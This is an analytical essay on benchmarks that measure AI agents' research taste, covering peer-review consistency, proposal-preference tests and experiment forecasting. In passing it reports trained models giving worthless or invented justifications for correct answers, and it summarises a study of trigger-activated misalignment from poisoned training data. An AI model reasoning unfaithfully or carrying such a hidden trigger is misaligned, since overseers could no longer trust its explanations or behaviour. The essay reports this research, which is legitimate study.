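NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first trial as programme chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The result surprised many researchers, but it was close to the forecasts. Cortes had predicted disagreement on 25% of papers and Lawrence on 20%, and the median forecast on the public platform SciCast was about 30%.

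The 2021 programme chairs repeated the trial with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. The committees agreed far less about which papers were the very best. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

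Reviewers often seem to agree more about weak work than about strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of such a gap is due to chance, because two committees that reject most papers will often reject the same ones. In the 2021 trial, a paper rejected by one committee had an 85% chance of rejection by the other, compared with 77% if decisions were random. A paper accepted by one had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 23% at random. Relative to chance, the committees agreed about equally well on rejected and accepted papers. The exception was the choice of papers for special presentations, where they did little better than chance. This suggests that a test asking agents to pick the best of several excellent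 ideas would have an especially unreliable answer key.

Even people who know the work well disagree about its quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors about their own submissions. When co-authors ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed on which was better about a third of the time. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the acceptance rate was about 26%.

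### The limits of expert agreement as a yardstick

Cortes and Lawrence divided each review score into three parts. The first is the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, with a variance of 1.28. The second is the reviewer's harshness across papers, with a variance of 0.24. The third is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper, with a variance of 1.27. Personal opinion therefore accounts for about half of the variation that remains after correcting for harshness.

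This limits how well any agent can do on a test that uses reviewers' choices as the right answers. Suppose the task is to say which of two randomly chosen papers is better. If the parts of the score follow normal distributions, as Cortes and Lawrence assume, two judges whose scores have correlation r will agree with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The correlation between two reviewers is about 0.5, so they agree on 67% of pairs, about as often as the co-authors did. A judge who saw the shared quality perfectly would have a correlation of 0.71 with a single reviewer and agree with that reviewer on 75% of pairs.

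| Source of the "right" answer | Agreement of another single reviewer | Agreement of an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 67% | 75% |
| Average of three reviewers | 71% | 83% |
| Average of ten reviewers | 74% | 90% |

An agent that agreed with individual reviewers on 74% of pairs would therefore be almost perfect by this measure. A score well above 75% would mean that it was predicting the reviewers' personal preferences, or perhaps that it had seen the answers. This ceiling would be lower if the benchmark used only papers of similar quality.

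Averaging over more reviewers makes scores more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones, though the narrow range of scores among accepted papers would also weaken the correlation. One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

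The reviewers' confidence in their own judgement had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than the reviewers' quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that these papers also attract more citations. If so, an agent could predict either reviewers or citations well by recognising clear writing. Cortes and Lawrence also imagine two committees that accept whichever papers list the most references. The committees would agree perfectly, and an agent could match them by counting references.

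## Agreement with the choices of human experts

Interpretability experiments have no agreed score, but researchers can still say which one they would rather run. Several groups therefore score models by how often they make the same choices as researchers. Some groups ask researchers directly, while others infer researchers' choices from what a field later cited or published, or from the history of a single project.

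### Preferences between proposals

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety graded them from 1 to 5. Four researchers graded each set independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their grades. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and graded them at least two points apart. This rule and a cap of ten appearances per proposal left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The model under test has to say which proposal that researcher graded higher.

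To estimate human-level agreement, Baig and colleagues used the grades of the two researchers who had separately discussed the same proposals. These grades favoured the same proposal as the labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had graded in full. If the labels and the outside grades are equally reliable and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time, which is also the score a perfect judge would get against the labels.

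As with the NIH panels, discussion alone did not bring the researchers into closer agreement with people who had not taken part in it. Across all judgements, agreement with the other pair of researchers went from 53% before the discussion to 49% after it. It rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, but each of those figures is based on fewer than 80 comparisons.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and Fable 5's true score could be from 50% to 70%.

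Fable 5 also has the highest score of 19 models, and if all 19 guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. The actual scores have a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the spread that guessing would produce. The TASTE results therefore can't show that any of these models judges proposals better than another, although they suggest that most of the models do worse than people. Reliably distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from chance would take about 190 independent pairs.

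TASTE's pairs aren't independent, because four of the proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those four, Fable 5 scores 62% and people score about 70%, a gap of 8 points with a standard error of about 9. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In the main test, a model predicts one researcher's grades. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

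One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to judge the proposals carefully. The researchers had 90 minutes to grade fifteen proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. The models worked from the text in the prompt. Someone choosing a four-month project would normally read related work first, and perhaps try a small experiment. The comparison also favours the researchers, who could talk to a colleague while each model worked alone. Before they talked, the researchers agreed with one another about as often as the models agreed with the labels. So it is more accurate to say that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs.

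Models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. When the questions were visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions and 31% of pairs from the same question. It often explained its choices by how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions said to disregard this. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points on average. An interpretability agent nearly always chooses among experiments that address the same question, so this weakness would matter a great deal if real. But there are only 18 same-question pairs, so the margin of error is about 23 points.

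The models also seem to detect something that researchers value but give it little weight in their own preferences. Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with their own. The models' preferences instead followed their ratings of importance, which correlated with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23.

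It is also unclear whose taste the benchmark represents. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. A model that classified the transcripts attributed 23% of the researchers' disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and 21% to different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. *TIGER* (2026) accepts such differences and treats taste as one researcher's relative preferences among ideas for the same request. Even three language models grading the same ideas by the same rubric had rank correlations of only 0.51 to 0.62 with one another.

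Almost certainly none of TASTE's 50 proposals involves SAE features or circuits. The human-written seed proposals came from AI control (keeping untrustworthy models from doing harm), model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave), and scalable oversight of systems more capable than people. The instructions to Opus 4.6 also excluded mechanistic interpretability beyond probes, because another team handled it. Researchers could easily create an interpretability version by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's first eight probes in the search for a Portuguese feature, recording how likely they think each explanation is, and voting on the ninth probe.

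*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares models' choices with researchers' plans for their own projects. Each of its 80 questions describes the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and offers two next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and the other taken from a similar paper. A model gets credit only if it picks the authors' step in both orders of the options, so random guessing scores 25%. Eight models scored between 45.0% and 67.5%.

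Ten people tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in one order only, and picked the authors' step in 61% of 95 answers. The best model would score about 75% on the same scale if its order-dependent answers count as half right. A rule that picks whichever option more closely resembles the project description would score 80%, so a model could outscore the people simply by recognising which option belongs to the paper.

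The models' disagreements with the authors seem to be real preferences. Trehan and Chopra reworded the prompt in four ways, one of which asked the models to predict what the authors would do. On average, the models kept between 67% and 81% of the choices in which they had consistently disagreed with the authors. In several recurring cases, the models preferred to scale up a method or test it more widely when the authors wanted to improve or apply it.

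### What a field goes on to cite and publish

*TastyBench* takes its reference from a whole field, using the speed at which papers collect citations. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. For each, a straight line describes the citations over the first 15 months:

citations(t) = a + bt

The slope b determines each paper's rank. A model reads a paragraph about the idea behind each paper, without the results, and chooses between two papers at a time. These choices produce a second ranking, and the score is the correlation between the two rankings.

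Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when asked directly which idea would gain citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, hardly helped. With 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.32 is indistinguishable from zero.

Mahajan and colleagues concluded only that the models did not have superhuman taste. To set a rough threshold for superhuman taste, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full introduction and methods section of each paper, which often reveal the results, and it scored 0.525. They reasoned that a model with superhuman taste should do at least that well from the idea alone, and no model came close. But no person took the test. If good researchers would also score near zero, the models could have human-level taste and *TastyBench* would not show it. The sample also includes only published papers with at least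 20 citations, so it can't show whether a model recognises an idea that won't work, and the citations may reflect a team's prestige or computing budget.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own ideas. The agents searched a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 in one of four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all. Zhong and colleagues then measured how closely the proposals resembled the papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

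They did this separately for citations and for ideas. The citation overlap between two documents is the number of papers both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Let A be the average overlap between each proposal and the human paper closest to it, and B the average overlap between each human paper and the proposal closest to it. The score is

citation match = 2AB / (A + B)

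A population of agents that kept rewriting one typical proposal could get a high A, but B would be low because most human papers would have no agent proposal close to them.

To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a model judge checks whether any of the five most similar proposals agrees with it under each heading. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under that heading, so rarer agreements count for more. Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach, so a matching problem counts for 1.8 and a matching approach for 4.6.

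Human papers don't resemble one another very closely by these measures. In machine learning systems they score 20.8% on citations and 13.6% on ideas. Across all areas, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Part of this shortfall arises because a human paper on machine learning systems can be matched with any of more than 5,000 others, while each population of agents wrote only 300 proposals. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged some populations to the size of the human field, the populations' scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. Researchers writing the 2026 papers could also read one another's new work, while the agents' library stopped in 2025, and extra proposals can't make up for that difference.

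The agents matched the human experts' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches. For example, some models are made of many "experts", only a few of which work on any given word, and fetching an expert that isn't in memory takes time. The human authors retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One agent instead proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which experts it would need, and fetching them early. The agent identified a problem that people cared about and proposed a reasonable way to address it, but it would get no credit for its approach.

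Unmatched proposals may be bad or merely different. To find out which, eleven reviewers graded 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which was which. Half of the proposals had a matching human paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. The table shows average grades on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Overall | Expected success | Feasibility | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
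| 2026 papers | 49.5 | 70.7 | 75.4 | 62.5 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 54.2 | 66.2 | 58.7 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 46.6 | 61.5 | 57.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The grades for expected success support this to some extent, but the overall grades of matched and unmatched proposals differ by only 1.3 points. The comparison with human papers is less informative than it looks because those papers describe completed work, which reviewers would naturally expect to succeed. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, and may have graded the proposals lower for that reason.

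A bigger problem is that a higher matching score does not mean better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest overall grade, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching, but its proposals got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Perhaps vague proposals are easier to match. A laboratory that used this score to choose among the six would pick the model whose proposals reviewers graded lowest. None of the six is a top model such as Fable 5, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

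The score may still be useful for measuring how varied a group of agents is. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also finds that model-written ideas cluster around a narrower set of patterns than the ideas in human papers. This would matter to a laboratory that wants its agents to try a wide range of ideas.

### Predicting the next step in a project

Published papers usually leave out the dead ends, but the saved versions of a project's code often preserve them. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu et al., 2026) used a language model to reconstruct 13,271 research decisions from the code histories of 599 NeurIPS papers. A decision might be to add a baseline or replace part of a method. The NeurIPS teams later replaced about 12% of these decisions and dropped another 12%. Only about 4% of the papers considered had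 a usable history, so the sample favours teams that keep detailed public records.

The model under test is given the first one, two or three decisions in a project and predicts the next. A judge model awards up to two points for naming the right part of the project and up to two for the right kind of action, such as adding or removing something. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.33 out of 4 without advice and 1.62 with advice that Claude Opus 5 had distilled from the histories of 19 other projects. Advice distilled from final papers left the average at 1.33. When Gong and colleagues shuffled the order of the decisions before distilling the advice, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The order in which researchers try things, including the things they give up on, therefore seems to contain information that finished papers lack.

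There is no human score to compare these scores with, and two features of the scoring limit how well it measures taste. First, a prediction earns full marks for matching a decision that the researchers later regretted, and about a quarter of the decisions could be of this kind. Second, the scoring ignores specifics, which are often the whole decision in interpretability, though ignoring them is reasonable when the choice is between two batch sizes. In the Portuguese case, "compare with another language" would earn the same marks whether the language was Chinese or Galician, but only Galician would show whether a feature can tell Portuguese from its closest relative.

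Researchers can also hide part of a finished paper and ask a model to fill it in. In a 2026 test on four AI safety papers, Claude Opus 4.8 removed every experiment except the one behind the main finding, and seven models tried to predict the missing experiments. Opus 4.8 also judged the proposals, counting a hidden experiment as found only if a proposal varied the same thing in the same way. The table gives the average number of hidden experiments that three of the models found with 64 proposals per paper.

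| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a written specification of values | 8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their replies | 12 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Alignment and pretraining data | 9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Misalignment that only a trigger reveals | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The number of hidden experiments found depended more on the paper than on the model. Together, the models found all eight in the first paper but only two of the seven in the last. In that last paper, models trained on a mixture of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The five experiments that were missed concerned inoculation prompting, a way to limit the harm from bad training data by adding an instruction during training that asks for the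 bad behaviour. Someone who read the main finding would have no particular reason to think of this technique.

The models proposed other good experiments. For example, Sonnet 4.6 suggested giving the finished model to testers who hadn't seen the training data, to find out whether they could discover the trigger. A safety team needs to know this, but the suggestion received no credit because the authors hadn't run that experiment.

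With 64 attempts, a model can also score well by proposing nearly everything. An agent with a limited budget has to choose, so smaller numbers of proposals measure its taste better. With four proposals per paper, or sixteen in total, Fable 5 found about 6.5 hidden experiments and GPT-5.5 found about 6.7. This is a respectable hit rate, given that the authors' list was only one of many sensible ones.

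### Memorised papers

A model that has read a paper during training may remember what its authors did next. The designers of these tests mostly guard against this by using papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, but the dates when training data ended are approximate. Asking models whether they recognise a paper is also unreliable. In the test with hidden experiments, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both claimed to recognise the paper on pretraining data, which appeared after their training data ended. Given only its title, neither could name an author. A better check would be to give a model only the title and authors, ask it for details of the paper, and compare its answers with the guesses of a model that can't have seen it.

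There is little sign so far that memory of published papers has raised the scores. Four of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested may have seen some of the 2026 papers, and they reached 14% of the human level on ideas. The two older models, which can't have seen any, reached 26%. The models in *TastyBench* were released long after the papers they ranked, but still failed to identify which had done well. Memory is likely to be a bigger problem in interpretability tests built on a few famous circuits, because many later papers describe them.

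### Whether the preferred ideas turn out better

All the tests so far assume that researchers' choices are worth imitating. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked this by having people carry out research ideas about language models. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which expert reviewers had preferred those of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those of human experts. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, 24 from the agent and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

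| Average grade (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Model ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model-written ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. It is much clearer that their grades fell further, with overall grades dropping by 2.0 points for model ideas and 0.6 for human ideas. Reviewers of the finished work considered more factors and found weaknesses that had been easy to miss in the written ideas.

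The more worrying result for a test of taste is that grades given before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among model-written ideas, those that seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting afterwards. An agent that agreed perfectly with the first set of reviewers would have preferred the model-written ideas and gained nothing from it. Baig and colleagues filtered their labels much more carefully, but those labels are also opinions about proposals on paper, all written by models.

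This result has two limitations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may write ideas that hold up better. Si and colleagues also didn't let participants substantially change the proposed method. In a normal project, a researcher with good taste would notice problems in the first week and adjust the method, so an idea that fails as written might still lead to something useful.

The same check would need far fewer resources for short interpretability experiments. Experts could choose between two experiments on the Portuguese case, and an agent could then run both. Somebody would still have to judge which experiment the experts learned more from, but they would have the results to go on, and their judgements would show how often the experts' first choice was right.

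## Forecasting and ranking experiments before they run

In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers initially preferred model-written ideas, but those ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. Asking an agent to predict an experiment's result tests its judgement more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, and can save the compute for experiments with uncertain outcomes.

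Predicting results is only part of taste. An experiment can't provide more information than there is uncertainty about its result. If an agent is rightly 97% sure that an ablation will remove the Portuguese, running it will provide at most 0.19 bits of information on average. But an experiment with an uncertain result may also be uninformative. An agent could put exactly the right odds on the result of the linear probe in the Portuguese example and still waste its budget by running it, because those odds were the same under both hypotheses. The tests described here require only one forecast, but a test could catch this mistake by requiring two, one assuming that H1 is true and one assuming H2.

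### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + …] / n

Here p is the forecast, o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. Suppose an agent gives three experiments chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of passing, and only the first passes. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, so the score, which is their average, is 0.14. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. If the agent had also given the second experiment a 0.9 chance, that one overconfident forecast would have raised its score to 0.29, worse than always forecasting 50%.

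Someone who knows only that a share b of events occur, and forecasts b every time, gets a Brier score of b(1 − b), where lower is better. That is 0.25 when half the events occur but 0.16 when a fifth do. An agent that forecasts its own experiments can therefore improve its score by proposing experiments that nearly always pass or nearly always fail, so its score means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

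### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models which of two ideas for the same goal would do better, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They took both ideas in each pair from the results of one conference paper so that the conditions were comparable, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as better. A language model wrote descriptions of the ideas without the results, and students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers.

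Each test pair contains at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. The 6,000 pairs used for further training were older, and the search tool for related work returned only papers from before that date. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, a model got credit only if it picked the right idea when the two were shown in either order.

GPT-4.1 scored 52% before the extra training and 77% after it. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but that depends on how the guesses are made. A model with a fixed but arbitrary preference would score 50%, while one that tossed a coin for each answer would score 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have had some ability to rank ideas before the training. The improvement came from training on the answers alone, and the resulting model can't explain to a researcher why one idea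 is better than another. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, it scored only 48%.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) also judged 45 of the pairs. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), against 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. If the errors are independent, this 16-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points. The best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right 60.0% of the time. However, the researchers saw each pair in only one order, which made their test easier.

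The researchers hardly agreed with one another. On average, each sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had chosen at random. As with TASTE, they may have had too little time, so beating them is weak evidence that a model has better taste than a researcher working normally.

The trained system could have learned shortcuts, such as preferring the more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the losing one. The system apparently relies somewhat on such shortcuts, but it keeps most of its accuracy when they point to the losing idea.

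The strictest check against leakage used unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented in the project by Si and colleagues. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat its baseline and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Always predicting that the baseline would win would also match the system's accuracy if about two thirds of the new ideas had failed.

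Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that a much smaller model can learn the same task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, each judged on one benchmark, and used them to train Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Under the same two-order rule, its accuracy rose from 20% to 77.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. The trained model was right on 86% of pairs whose scores were about two standard deviations apart, but on 71% of those about one apart. The harder pairs matter more for an agent that has already discarded its bad ideas, because it would mostly be choosing between ideas with similar scores.

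That training carried over only partly to new fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the versions of Qwen3-8B that Mule and colleagues trained scored between 29% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best version scored 67.5%. Some of the 77.1% may come from memory, because the models could have already read about many of the NLP ideas in the test. Mule and colleagues split those ideas between training and testing within each period and didn't reserve the newest for testing.

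Mule and colleagues also tried to train models to explain their choices by rewarding correct answers that followed some reasoning. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training. When the reward penalised short replies, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Another often wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Both versions still picked the right idea more than 70% of the time, so a model can forecast well while giving worthless reasons. That would be a serious drawback in interpretability, where a researcher wants to know what an experiment would reveal about the mechanism.

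It is unclear whether any of this skill would transfer to interpretability, because both datasets consist of methods compared by benchmark score. Wen and colleagues also removed papers devoted to "understanding", a category that would include much of interpretability.

### Predicting the size of a result

Newer language models can forecast machine-learning results fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose and implement changes to working solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions. One change added a second model to a solution and averaged its predictions with the first model's, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five language models then read the code and each proposed change, and predicted the new score.

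Claude Opus 5.5 best predicted the results of 269 changes, with an R² of 0.49 and the correct direction 82% of the time. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right 69% of the time. If predictions and results are normally distributed, picking the change that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield about 70% of the gain from picking the best one. Models showed no preference for their own ideas.

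These figures probably overstate how well the models judge their own plans. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, to get a spread of outcomes. An agent normally chooses among changes it expects to help, and a narrower range of outcomes is harder to rank. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

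Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, since Opus 5.5, for example, predicted an improvement of only about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual improvement was two. But a sensible forecaster who can't foresee everything will stay close to the average, so the largest results will nearly always exceed the forecasts. An agent choosing experiments needs to know what result to expect given a forecast. The reported figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so by this measure its forecasts were slightly too extreme.

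Researchers also forecast after an experiment has started, when they decide whether to let it finish, an option that Weitzman's search rule left out. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first fifth of 682 training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth curves, the best models barely beat a curve-fitting program that had no information about the experiment. The models' knowledge helped more on noisy curves, and it helped most when the early curve gave no sign of what would follow. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the part the models had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs of these runs correctly from a description of the change. However, no model could reliably predict which runs would fail.

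An agent training an SAE could use such forecasts, because an SAE's training error is also a curve over time. In a pilot by Zhao and colleagues, using forecasts to choose which runs to continue saved at least a third of the training budget. But a low final error does not guarantee that the features will be useful.

### When agents forecast their own experiments

Unlike most of the tests above, *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) let agents choose the question. Its test, rTaste, gave six models seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, too recent for much follow-up work to exist. Each model read a paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. It did this once alone and once as a team of four copies, in which two wrote drafts, one criticised them and one made the final selection. One model refused one paper when working alone, which left 83 sets of five, or 415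 experiments.

For each experiment, the agent had to name one statistic and a threshold it would have to pass. Once the five experiments were fixed, the agent gave each a probability of passing and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. A separate model, either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then tried to carry out every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU. All but three succeeded, some after a second attempt by the other model. Because even low-ranked experiments were run, Kanke could check what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which the record of human science almost never allows.

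Three models audited the results. They counted an experiment as sound if it followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and they rated its research value from 0 to 3. Two models also searched for earlier work on the same question. Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable (a rating of at least 2) and new. The four larger models averaged about three such experiments in every five, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models.

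An experiment easily counts as new when the paper is only weeks old, so Kanke asked three model reviewers whether each experiment went beyond the paper and whether other researchers would have thought of it. The reviewers judged only 73 of the 194 experiments to be both non-obvious and beyond the paper, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote two thirds of those. In contrast, when one paper included an argument that its method gave correct results, all four larger models, alone and in teams, began with the same check of that argument. Kitcher's chemists also had this problem of everyone making the same reasonable choice, and running more copies of one model would do little to solve it.

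### How good the forecasts were

Across all experiments, the agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. Forecasts based only on the pass rate for the other six papers scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict results. The table compares each model's forecasts with a constant forecast equal to the exact pass rate of that model's own experiments.

| Model that proposed the experiments | Share that passed | Agent's Brier score | Score from always forecasting that share | Reduction in error |
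|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | −22% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | 20% |

GPT-6 Astra scored far better than Opus 5.5, but mostly because Astra's experiments seldom passed. After adjusting for that, the two models are fairly close, especially given that there were only about 70 experiments per model.

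Kanke tested whether reading the code and searching the literature helps an agent forecast its own experiments, by comparing the agents with fresh copies of all six models that were given only the paper and the five plans. The agents did no better than the fresh copies. The difference in Brier score was 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 against them. The design may partly explain this, since each plan had to be detailed enough for a stranger to carry out and therefore contained most of what the agent knew.

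The average of the six outside forecasts did better, with a Brier score of 0.179. The outsiders' individual scores averaged 0.193, almost the same as the agents' own, so the better result isn't evidence that they knew more. When forecasters disagree, averaging their forecasts always gives a lower Brier score than the average of their individual scores, because some of their errors cancel. A laboratory could benefit from this by asking several models for a forecast before it uses a day of compute.

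### The first choice and the order of writing

The agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because taking the experiment the agent had written first would have worked about as well. The ranking did better than that by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

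The two choices are similar because the agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they had written them. They ranked the first one highest 47% of the time, versus the 20% expected if order made no difference. They also tended to write the obvious experiments first. Each model had separately listed ten follow-ups to each paper, and 61% of the experiments written first matched something on these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

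This doesn't prove that the agents were biased towards whatever came first. The auditors saw the five experiments in random order and still valued the first-written one most in about 35% of cases. An agent may use its judgement when it decides what to write down first, and have little to add when it ranks the list. Someone could separate the two explanations by shuffling the plans and having a fresh copy of the model rank them.

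### Preferring experiments that are likely to pass

The agents' top choices passed 47% of the time and their bottom choices 29%, so the agents tended to favour experiments that would come out as they had predicted. This is a poor way to choose experiments if the goal is to learn from them.

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated the problem in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects the rule is "numbers rising by two" will naturally try 8, 10, 12 and be told it fits. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown the guess was too narrow. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to eleven models, all older than the ones in rTaste. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than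 triples that contradicted it. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider opposites or alternatives raised the share of rules they found from 42% to 56% on average.

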